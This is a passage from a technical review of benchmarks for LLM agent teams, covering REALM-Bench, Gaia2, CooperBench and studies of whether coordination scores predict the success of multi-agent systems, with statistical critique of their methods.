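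They conclude that behaviour in the games robustly predicts the outcomes, even after accounting for the models' scores on general benchmarks. The clearest result comes from a game in which players draw on a common pool to improve their own work. Models that took more from the pool wrote worse reports on all three measures. Taking one standard deviation more was associated with a completeness score 0.23 lower.

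The other results are harder to use. In a game where everyone's payoff depends on the player who puts in the least effort, models that put in more effort wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource was associated with much higher report quality (+0.65), but with much lower quality (−0.52) in a version of the game where players could punish each other. Large, opposite effects from two similar games suggest the statistical model had trouble separating one game's effect from the other's.

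The evidence is also weaker than 3,473 observations would normally provide. A model's behaviour in the games is the same in every observation of that model, so there are only 41 cases to compare. The published formula has no term for other differences between models, which probably makes the margins of error too small.

Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't have this problem. Theory-of-mind prompting made the agents more cooperative in the games, but in the science teams it raised completeness by only 0.02 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. An improvement in a game may therefore carry over very little to more complex work.

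Agents working on software fail in many of the same ways as agents in the kitchens. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same program, and the two features often affected the same code. A task counted as complete if the combined code passed the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Agents sent vague or late messages, left questions unanswered and broke promises about what they would change. Unanswered requests and duplicated work also appear in *Beyond Task Success*, which makes it more plausible that these weaknesses are not specific to cooking games.

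In ALEM, removing messages cut the coordination scores of both models tested by more than half. In CooperBench, however, letting agents send messages reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't help them complete more tasks. The studies used different models, which may explain part of the difference. It probably also matters that agents in ALEM can see much of what their teammates are doing, while agents in CooperBench work in separate copies and have to trust a partner's description of code they can't see.

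General ability isn't a reliable guide to cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found that capability didn't predict cooperation across eight models in a game where agents were told to help each other and lost nothing by doing so. GPT-5.4's results in ALEM suggest the same. For software work, a developer would learn more by testing a team of agents on a few dozen tasks from their own codebase, with each agent limited to the files and messages it would have in actual use.

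## REALM-Bench and Gaia2: planning, adaptation and coordination in one test suite

Most of the benchmarks above focus on one or two components. REALM-Bench and Gaia2 each cover planning, adaptation and coordination, but divide them differently. REALM-Bench sets planning problems and lists separate measures of how an agent handles each one. Gaia2 sorts its tasks by the ability each is meant to require and scores only whether the agent succeeds.

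### REALM-Bench: eleven planning problems

Geng and Chang (2025), in *REALM-Bench*, published eleven problems in February 2025, ranging from a tour of five campus buildings to disaster relief and the construction of a data centre. A tester can make each problem harder in three ways: by adding plans that run in parallel, by adding dependencies between them, and by making disruptions more frequent or more severe. The suite has five measures:

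- **Planning quality:** how effective is the initial plan?
- **Coordination:** how well does the system manage the parallel strands of the plan?
- **Adaptation:** how does it respond to disruptions?
- **Resource management:** does it resolve conflicts over resources?
- **Constraint satisfaction:** does it keep to the problem's constraints?

The February version has no formulas for these, although some problems add their own measures, such as total distance driven. "Coordination" here concerns the parts of a plan, so a single model that writes the whole schedule could score well without working with other agents.

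Three of the problems also have a version with disruptions, which should let a tester compare the same task with and without them. The ride-sharing pair doesn't allow this, because the disrupted version also has five passengers instead of four and different starting points for the cars. The data-centre problem has a more basic fault, because the required number of processors is a million in its text but 100,000 in its table.

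### A Thanksgiving dinner before and after a delay

The Thanksgiving pair is better matched. Sarah is hosting dinner near Boston at 6:00 p.m. James lands at 1:00 and rents a car. Emily lands at 2:30 and needs a ride. Michael arrives by car at 3:00, and someone has to pick up Grandma. The turkey takes four hours, and somebody must be at home while it cooks. The airport is an hour from both Sarah's house and Grandma's, and the two houses are half an hour apart.

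In the disrupted version, James's flight lands late, by three hours in Geng and Chang's example. The schedules below use that delay and the problem's figures, but leave out time for luggage and the rental desk.

| | Original plan | Same plan, flight delayed | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey goes in, Sarah at home | 2:00 | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| James and Emily leave the airport | 2:30 | 4:00 | 4:00 |
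| Grandma's lift | James, 3:30 | James, 5:00 | Michael, 3:30 |
| Everyone is home | 4:00 | 5:30 | 5:00 |

James learns of the delay at 10:00 a.m. Geng and Chang write that current systems don't react until 1:00 p.m., the original landing time, and waste three hours of warning. They give no count of runs to support this. The warning could be useful, since Michael might set out earlier and fetch Emily, but dinner is on time even if nobody changes the plan. With a four-hour delay, everyone would get home at 6:30 under the old plan and at exactly 6:00 under the revised one. A tester who wants adaptation to affect the outcome should therefore choose the longer delay.

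*Constraint satisfaction* would be the easiest of the five measures to automate, and models break these constraints. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a Thanksgiving plan in which Sarah left the house while the turkey was in the oven. In the wedding problem, DeepSeek R1 gave the wrong location for one driver after a disruption. A program that tracks people and cars could catch both errors without a judge.

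### The runs that Geng and Chang report

The main reported comparison involves ride-sharing without disruptions. Three cars are available to take four passengers to the airport, and each car holds two. The best solution uses two cars and covers 87 km. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both used all three cars and covered 123 km. Everyone arrived on time in both cases. Geng and Chang call the difference a 41 percent improvement, but the best solution is only 29 percent shorter than the models' routes, which were 41 percent longer than it.

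This is a useful result about planning, but it is a single number from a single problem. The number measures the outcome and doesn't separate planning quality from coordination.

A second run shows why somebody has to calculate the scores. Geng and Chang linked several agents in a chain: one collected data, one planned routes, one assigned cars and one monitored progress. The first agent made up a map of San Francisco. The second planned a 20-minute trip from Downtown to Union Square, with the passenger arriving at 9:20, ten minutes before the deadline. On the first agent's map, the fastest route takes 55 minutes, so the passenger would arrive at 9:55, but the monitoring agent reported that the car was on schedule.

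The agents did their jobs in the right order and each passed its result to the next, so a judge grading the handovers might well approve. Geng and Chang included the run to show that the problem can be implemented and didn't score it.

Later work moved toward scheduling. In May 2025, *ALAS* (Chang and Geng, 2025) reported new best results for its own planner on job-shop scheduling, in which many jobs compete for the same machines. After a disruption, the planner repairs the affected part of the schedule instead of rebuilding all of it. In August, Geng and Chang revised the benchmark under a title that mentions scheduling. Job-shop problems have a clear score, the time at which the last job finishes, but it again measures the outcome and doesn't separate the quality of the initial plan from the quality of the repairs.

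### Gaia2: a simulated phone with a running clock

Meta released Gaia2 in September 2025. It tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 101 tools for using 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 800 scenarios written by people, 160 for each of the first five groups below. The last two groups reuse a subset of 160 scenarios under altered conditions.

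- **Execution:** make many changes in the right order, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under.
- **Search:** find and combine facts, such as the city where most of the user's friends live.
- **Ambiguity:** notice that a request is impossible, contradictory or unclear, and report it.
- **Adaptability:** respond to a consequence of an earlier action, such as a reply to an email.
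- **Time:** act at the right moment, for example ordering a taxi if nobody answers within three minutes.
- **Noise:** cope with failing tools, changed tool descriptions and irrelevant messages.
- **Agent2Agent:** work through other agents that control the apps.

In many simulations, nothing happens until the agent acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind Gaia2, contrasts these simulations with its own, where the clock runs continuously. If a model thinks for two minutes, two minutes pass on the simulated phone, and a message from a friend may arrive in the meantime.

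Each scenario contains a graph of events. Some occur at a set time, and others follow a particular action, as when a reply arrives after the agent sends a message. Before each call to the model, the software adds any new notifications to the model's input. By default, these cover new messages and cancelled rides but not new products in the shop, so an agent waiting for a pair of shoes to appear there has to keep checking.

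Suppose the user asks for the family's streaming password. The agent asks the user's mother for it in the chat app and tells the user it has done so. The user then asks the agent to forward the password to his father as soon as it arrives. While the agent is looking through the chat, the mother replies by email. The agent now has to stop searching the chat, open the email and forward the password.

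### Checking every change the agent makes

Gaia2's checker ignores how the agent looks for information. It compares only the actions that change something, such as sending an email, with the shortest sequence that completes the task. The check has several parts:

1. The agent must have used the same tools for changes, the same number of times.
2. Each action must match one in the reference. Details such as the recipient must be identical, while a language model judges whether the text of a message is equivalent.
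3. Actions that depend on others must come after them. Independent actions can come in any order.
4. If an action is due at a certain time, the agent must perform it between 5 seconds early and 25 seconds late.

A run fails if any part fails. The checker agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 runs, and 99 percent of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model that judged everything in one pass agreed with the labels on 72 percent, and 53 percent of the runs it accepted were correct.

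An agent must make the same number of changes as the reference. If it puts a meeting on the wrong day, notices, deletes it and adds it again, it has made three changes instead of one, so it fails even though the final calendar is correct. Froger and colleagues defend checking the whole sequence, partly for safety, because it distinguishes an agent that was right the first time from one that had to correct itself. That distinction matters much more for an email, which can't be taken back, than for a calendar entry that was corrected within seconds.

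In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this affects scores. On English runs, the checker's agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.71 to 0.73. Where the language model made a judgment, kappa was at least 0.93, which suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the fixed rules. Their reviewers also found that counting actions made agents appear to fail more often than they did. This is awkward for a benchmark of adaptability, since correcting a mistake is a small adaptation.

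### Results by group

The table comes from Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* and shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. The entries date from September 2025, and the leaderboard has had no new ones since.

| | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 |
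| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 1.7 | 17.3 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best average, 42.1 percent, but failed every task in the Time group. When Froger and colleagues ran that group again without counting the model's thinking time, GPT-5's score rose from 0 to 34.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the tasks but was too slow to do it in time. The timed score is the relevant one for a user who needs a taxi in three minutes, but a developer also needs the untimed score to tell whether the model should be faster or better at planning.

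Thinking time may also have lowered GPT-5's score on Agent2Agent. GPT-5 did better with high reasoning than with low in every group except Time and Agent2Agent. More reasoning is unlikely to make a model worse at delegating, but every exchange with another slow agent uses up time. This is a guess, since Froger and colleagues don't report Agent2Agent scores with the thinking time removed.

Grok 4's adaptability score of 4.4 percent is weak evidence of how well it adapts, because the model completed only 8.8 percent of Execution tasks and Froger and colleagues often got empty responses from xAI's service while testing it.

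Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 are a more informative pair. Their execution scores were almost the same and Gemini was far better at search, yet DeepSeek completed 31 percent of the Adaptability tasks and Gemini 17.5 percent. So the Adaptability tasks do seem to measure something that the execution and search tasks don't. Across all 16 leaderboard entries, however, execution and adaptability scores have a correlation of 0.96, and most of the differences in adaptability match differences in general competence.

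Newer results are less detailed. In August 2026, Caciolai and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four of the groups in English and ten other languages. Search was still the easiest, followed by execution, adaptability and ambiguity. Translation lowered each model's combined score, the share of scenarios solved at least once in three attempts, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. An agent can lose points on an adaptability task through a language error, such as misreading a plural. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55 percent of the gap to the agents, 35 percent to translation errors and 10 percent to the checker.

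Higher Gaia2 scores may also come from training on similar scenarios. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on some of the public Gaia2 scenarios and tests them on others that have the same apps and tools but different users' data. This is a legitimate use, and Froger and colleagues designed the checker partly for training. But a model trained this way has practised the format of the adaptability tasks, so a higher score may not mean that it adapts better to other kinds of change.

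### When agents replace the apps

In the Agent2Agent group, the main agent can no longer open the calendar or send a chat message itself. An "app-agent" controls each app. The main agent sends it a request in plain language, and the app-agent uses the tools, reports back and waits for another request. To find out where most of the user's friends live, for example, the main agent has to ask one app-agent who the user chats with and another where those people live. By default, the same model plays every role.

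This tests delegation more than teamwork. App-agents don't negotiate or take on work unasked, and one agent with direct access could do the whole task. The score also depends heavily on how well the app-agents use their tools. Froger and colleagues tested this by mixing a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick, with Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Team | Success |
|---|---|
| Llama in every role | 8.5% |
| One model as main agent, the other as app-agents | 16.2% and 18.3% |
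| Claude in every role | 29.3% |

Replacing Llama with Claude in either role roughly doubled the all-Llama team's score, to 16.2 percent in one case and 18.3 percent in the other. (The Gaia2 paper's text and table are inconsistent about which mixed team got which score.) If Claude is better in both roles partly because it makes fewer mistakes with tools, then the Agent2Agent score partly measures individual skill, which is also a problem with the cooperative games.

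### A behaviour within a run, or success on chosen tasks

REALM-Bench's five measures score parts of a single run. An agent could plan the dinner well but respond badly to the delay, and it would get a separate score for each. Gaia2 gives each run one result and builds an agent's profile by averaging results within different groups of tasks. Froger and colleagues call these groups dominant "flavors" rather than independent dimensions, because a Time task, for example, usually requires search and execution as well.

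Gaia2's method has clear advantages. As in the cooperative games, agents earn no points for polite messages, and nobody has to define a good response to a disruption beyond completing the task. But each group of tasks is named for the ability the testers wanted to test, and an agent can fail the tasks for unrelated reasons.

The Adaptability group has a specific version of this problem. The agent first carries out the user's request, and only then does the change occur. In the standard set-up, the software triggers the change only if the first part passed the check. For scenarios with two parts, the group's score is therefore

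$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{first part correct}) \times P(\text{second part correct} \mid \text{first part correct})$$

Only the second factor concerns adapting. Two invented agents can have the same score for opposite reasons:

| | First part correct | Then adapts correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| Agent B | 84% | 50% | 42% |

Agent A needs help with ordinary tasks and agent B with changes. Meta could publish both factors from records it already has. The second factor would resemble ToolMaze's recovery rate and have the same weakness, because an agent that gets through the first part only on easy tasks would face only easy changes.

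The changes are also less surprising than you'd expect from the group's name. The user has to state in the request what the agent may do if something changes, so that the correct response is unambiguous. In one task, the user is viewing a property with a friend and tells the agent to reschedule if she suggests another time. The agent has to notice her suggestion and act on it, but it doesn't have to discover that its plan has failed, as it would with one of ToolMaze's hidden faults.

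Scores for behaviour within a run have the opposite problem, because they can reward differences that don't affect the outcome. A planner that reacts to James's delay at 10:00 would deserve a better adaptation score than one that reacts at 1:00, but both get everyone to dinner on time. If developers optimised for that score, they might get an agent that reschedules the family after every text message. Someone also has to judge whether a plan that needed revising halfway through was a bad plan or whether the world may have changed.

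Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, try to automate this decision. In their system, an agent that receives a subtask can pause, present evidence, and ask the lead agent for a different goal or other tools. A language model then decides whether the lead agent's original instructions caused the problem. The instructions count as the cause if they were unclear, but not if the user changed the requirements during the run. Feng and colleagues use these decisions to train the lead agent, but a test could also use them to separate plan quality from adaptability.

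The two approaches are simpler to combine in Gaia2's Noise group, because its scenarios also exist without the noise. On the subset of 160 scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 31.2 percent without noise, 23.8 percent with the standard amount and 8.1 percent with a lot of it. Dividing 23.8 by 31.2 gives a fault robustness of 0.76, which comes much closer to measuring one ability than the 23.8 alone. The leaderboard doesn't list noise-free scores for those 160 scenarios, so readers can't make the same calculation for the other models.

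## Do component scores predict a system's overall performance?

Plan scores hardly predicted success on ALFWorld. In a larger test, this time of coordination, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* and built an equation to predict success, partly from measures of coordination. The current version of the paper covers 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one team design on one benchmark. The equation explains 37 percent of the variation in held-out results, but the coordination measures contribute very little to that.

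### One agent against four kinds of team

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent gives work to three others and checks what they return.
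- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the others, who can also message each other to a limited extent.

The best and worst teams below are averages over the models, and the changes are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
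| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Financial research is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting a diorite wall in PlanCraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of three steps: look up the recipe, move the blocks and craft the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

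All configurations used the same tools and prompts. Kim and colleagues also describe the computation as matched, but the match appears from the settings to have been loose. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three debating agents could take 27 in total. The centralised team had almost the same average success rate as the single agent but less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain in financial research may therefore come from extra computation. The losses in PlanCraft are more convincing because the teams did worse despite the extra computation.

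### What the coordination measures contain

Kim and colleagues measured five properties of each team design. Let $S$ be the success rate, $T$ the number of turns the team takes and $T_1$ the number a single agent takes. Then

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T-T_1}{T_1} \qquad\qquad \text{efficiency} = \frac{S}{T/T_1}$$

A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent took 7.2, so the team's overhead was 285 percent. The team's success rate was 0.463, which gives an efficiency of 0.12.

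| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.466 | 0.370 | 0.477 | 0.463 | 0.452 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

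Efficiency is the success rate divided by (1 + overhead), so it adds no information beyond those two measures. It is also an awkward predictor of success because success is part of its formula.

The study defines redundancy both as the similarity of the agents' outputs and as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. These definitions can give different results because two agents can do the same subtask and reach different answers.

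The error amplification figure of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, based on the tokens in the run records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Independent teams failed 63 percent of the time and single agents failed 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2.

### How the equation predicts success

The equation has 20 terms. The researchers rescaled each predictor to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $I$ for the model's general ability, $k$ for the number of tools, $n$ for the number of agents, $P_1$ for single-agent success and $E$ for efficiency, seven of the terms are

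$$\hat{P} = 0.430 + 0.126\,I + 0.166\log(1+k) + 0.250\,P_1 + 0.040\log(1+n) - 0.236\,P_1\log(1+n) - 0.096\,E\,k + \dots$$

The interaction term, which contains both $P_1$ and $n$, has a negative sign, so adding agents helps less when a single agent already performs well.

To test the equation, the researchers fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every configuration once. They measured accuracy with $R^2$. For actual results $y_i$, predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and the average result $\bar{y}$,

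$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The researchers built the equation up in stages:

| Predictors | $R^2$ on held-out configurations |
|---|---|
| General ability, tools and number of agents | 0.360 |
| Plus the five coordination measures | 0.363 |
| Plus single-agent success | 0.358 |
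| Plus interactions | 0.373 |

The coordination measures raised $R^2$ by 0.003. The full equation's gain of 0.013 is also far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.170 between the five rounds of testing. None of the five measures has a statistically significant effect of its own. The full equation has the worst AIC of the four, a score that penalises extra terms and is better when lower, although the study calls it the best by that measure.

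An $R^2$ of 0.373 also means that the typical prediction error is only about 21 percent smaller than if you guessed the average every time. Replacing general ability with each model's average single-agent success on the six benchmarks raises $R^2$ to 0.413, but that average includes some of the results the equation has to predict.

The study measured coordination too coarsely for these results to show that it is unimportant. The researchers gave each team design one value per measure and used that value for every model and benchmark. The equation therefore can't be used to test whether a debating team that duplicates less work does better than another debating team. Six of the predictors (the five measures and the number of agents) also depend on the design alone, but five designs allow only four independent comparisons, so the data can't show which of the six causes a difference between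 designs.

Much of the unexplained variation probably comes from the tasks. The equation has no term for how easily a task divides into parts, which seems to be the main difference between financial research and crafting. The researchers rated the complexity of each benchmark from 0 to 1, partly by how badly teams did on it, but Finance Agent and PlanCraft got almost the same rating (0.41 and 0.42). Chance also contributes. On the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, each success rate comes from 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of AI coding teams, the margin for ten runs was about 30 points.

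### Choosing a team with the equation

An equation that predicts success rates poorly can still identify the best design. Kim and colleagues report that their equation identified the best design for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 54 percent for an equation that used only the model's ability. But the data used to fit their equation included other results from the same benchmark, so a fairer comparison would be with a simple rule that always picks whichever design did best on that benchmark with other models. The equation did not predict success rates well on benchmarks that were left out of the fitting.

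It also wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best at web research for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with a 56 percent success rate for each. The hybrid teams scored 39, 44 and 40 percent respectively, while the best teams, all centralised or decentralised, scored 48 to 50 percent.

The study's best-known result is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This threshold comes from the two terms in the equation that contain only the number of agents ($n$) and single-agent success ($P_1$). Together they equal $\log(1+n)\,(0.040 - 0.236\,P_1)$, which becomes negative when $P_1$ is more than 0.17 standard deviations above average. But the confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be much higher or lower.

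Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding because single-agent success remains a significant predictor after they correct for similarities between results from the same benchmark. But that result shows only that configurations do better where single agents do well. The evidence for saturation is the interaction, whose p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 after the same correction.

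They also checked the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether a team would win in 15. This check compares the single agent with the best of four teams, which favours the teams when scores are noisy. The published scores fit the threshold in 13 of the 16 cases when the single agent is compared with the average of the four teams instead. That is still a good result, and it suggests, as a rule of thumb, trying a single agent first and expecting less from a team if that agent already does well.

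The rule may not carry over to customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent was a better choice than a team at every level of ability tested, and cost a fraction as much. Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so a lead agent can't divide the work in advance. However, only two of the tested combinations were clearly below 45 percent, and the lead agent couldn't see full descriptions of the tools. With a different simulated customer, one comparison changed from a tie to a 10-point win for the team.

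### Coordination or extra computation

In a survey from May, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) points out that a team of agents can succeed more often just because it makes more attempts, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show better coordination. Zhang recommends also reporting how much time parallel work saves, how useful the agents' messages are and how much overhead coordination adds.

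Another solution is to give a single agent the same amount of computation as a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did this for questions that require combining several facts. One agent and five kinds of team each got the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest. With 100 tokens, it averaged 29 percent and a debating team averaged 37 percent, although neither had room for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39 percent and the debating team 38 percent.

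Tran and Kiela also explain why a single agent should have an advantage. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. With $I(Y;X)$ for the amount of information that $X$ contains about $Y$,

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Summarising the material can lose information about the answer but can't add any (the data processing inequality). The inequality applies to an ideal reader, though, and real models overlook things in long or cluttered text, so a team that filters the text first could do better. It also assumes that one agent can read everything, which isn't true if company rules divide the files between departments.

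Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies and separated the effect of coordination from that of computation. Let $p_{\text{team}}$ be the team's success rate, $p_1$ that of one run by a single agent, and $p_{\text{same}}$ the best that non-communicating runs could achieve with the team's resources. Then

$$p_{\text{team}} - p_1 = \underbrace{(p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{same}})}_{\text{coordination}} + \underbrace{(p_{\text{same}} - p_1)}_{\text{computation}}$$

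In one of the nine studies, five agents answered questions and then debated their answers. A majority vote was right 74.7 percent of the time before the debate, but the agents were right only 71.5 percent of the time after it. The debate therefore made the result about 3 points worse, though it was still 4.5 points better than the 67.0 percent average for a single run.

Nine studies compared teams of agents with both a single run and repeated runs by one agent. Teams beat the single run in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they did not beat the repeated runs. Most of those 53 leads over a single run were small enough to be chance. The nine studies are also not a fair sample of the field, since six were sceptical audits of team methods.

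A single agent doesn't always outperform a team when both use the same amount of computation. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that well-tuned teams used computation more efficiently. The best method was mixture-of-agents, in which several models answer and another combines their answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, mixture-of-agents scored 7 points below voting with equal computation. Results probably depend on the model, the task and how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

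Even when a team of agents wins at equal computation, it may not be because they shared useful information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gave five agents different clues to a question they could answer only by sharing them. Agents that debated were right 18.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for a vote among 30 runs that used almost the same computation. But when the researcher replaced the agents' messages with ones about other questions, they were right 24.8 percent of the time, about the rate for random guessing. One agent with all the clues was right 92.5 percent of the time.

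A simpler check is to leave out runs in which the agents had nothing to share. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, agents coordinate through a shared store of information, so if the store is empty, any difference between two ways of coordinating can only be noise.

### Are the components distinct?

If plan quality, adaptability and coordination all reflect one general ability, three scores tell a developer little more than one. The obvious test is to score many systems on all three and calculate the correlations, allowing for how much random scoring errors lower them. If $r$ is the correlation between two qualities, and $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of their scores, the correlation to expect between the scores is

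$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

If two qualities correlate at 0.8 but each is measured with a reliability of 0.5, their scores would correlate at only 0.4. A better test measures each component in two ways. For example, adaptability could be measured by a judge's ratings and by how the system responds to deliberate tool faults. If the components are distinct, the two adaptability scores should correlate with each other more than either does with plan quality.

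Scores with different names can measure almost the same thing. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers on satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return. The raters agreed well with each other, with alphas of 0.76 to 0.83. But the five ratings had correlations of 0.61 to 0.97 with one another, and the researchers conclude that they mostly reflect a single impression that the conversation felt good.

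People's ratings of the agent had little or no correlation with verified success (−0.17 to 0.09). The agent had failed in 57.5 percent of the conversations that people found satisfying, about the same rate as in the whole sample. In one set-up, the researchers cut the agent off after a few steps, so it never completed a task, but its satisfaction rating still averaged 4.64 out of 7.

*GAUGE* shows that component scores can collapse into one factor even when raters agree well. It did not test plan quality, adaptability or coordination, so it doesn't show whether those three would do the same. The risk is probably greatest when one judge scores every component from a single transcript.

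Better evidence and instructions can help a judge. In *GAUGE*, a judge that was given the tool calls and told to check whether the agent resolved the task did much better than the satisfaction ratings. Of the conversations it rated highly, 20 percent had failed, compared with 40 percent of all conversations. Its ranking of 25 agents was also close to their ranking by verified success, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, as they often are when a developer has to choose between agents, it rated the worse one higher 31 percent of the time.

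Other studies offer little direct evidence. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations among eleven measures, including collaboration and adaptability. But the researchers simulated the data from distributions they chose, so the correlations can't show how these qualities relate in real agents. Their adaptability score also measures a different quality, which is how much an agent improves after seeing a few examples.

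Even component scores that measure distinct things may fail to predict a system's overall performance. *Coordination Matters* (2026), a study of agents that don't use language models, found that a team's overall performance can improve even as its members more often choose the same task. Avoiding duplicated work is part of coordination, but a little duplication may not matter if the team has more agents than it needs.

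### Averaging or multiplying the scores

Suppose one system scores 0.9 for plan quality, 0.9 for coordination and 0.3 for adaptability, and another scores 0.7 for all three. The two systems tie if the overall score is the average, which is 0.7 for both. If it is the product, the second system ranks higher, with 0.343 against 0.243.

To see when each rule suits, treat the scores as probabilities of doing that part of the job well enough:

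| Kind of work | Calculation | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Each task needs only one component, and each component is needed equally often | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 3 | 0.70 |
| Every task needs all three | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.243 |
| Every task needs planning and coordination, but only one in ten needs adapting | 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) | 0.753 |

Averaging the component scores lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is reasonable if different tasks test different abilities. Multiplying them suits work in which one failure ruins the result, such as when a travel agent plans a trip perfectly but can't cope with a cancelled flight. In the third row, the same weakness has little effect because cancellations are rare.

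Multiplying also assumes that the three kinds of failure occur independently. If every task needs all three components, the success rate could be as high as 0.3 when failures tend to fall on the same tasks, or as low as 0.1 when they overlap as little as possible.

None of these rules follows from the definitions of the components, which describe kinds of behaviour but not how often a task needs each one or whether one can compensate for another. The scores usually aren't probabilities either, so a plan that gets 2 out of 3 from a judge doesn't have a 67 percent chance of working. The product of the scores also depends on how you rescale them. On a scale from 1 to 5, a score of 4 becomes 0.8 if you divide by 5, but 0.75 if you set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1.

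In an equal-weight average, components whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. If nearly all systems score between 0.85 and 0.95 for plan quality but anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 for adaptability, the average ranks them almost entirely by adaptability. If the scores are multiplied instead, a single-agent system given a 0 for coordination gets 0 overall, however well it works.

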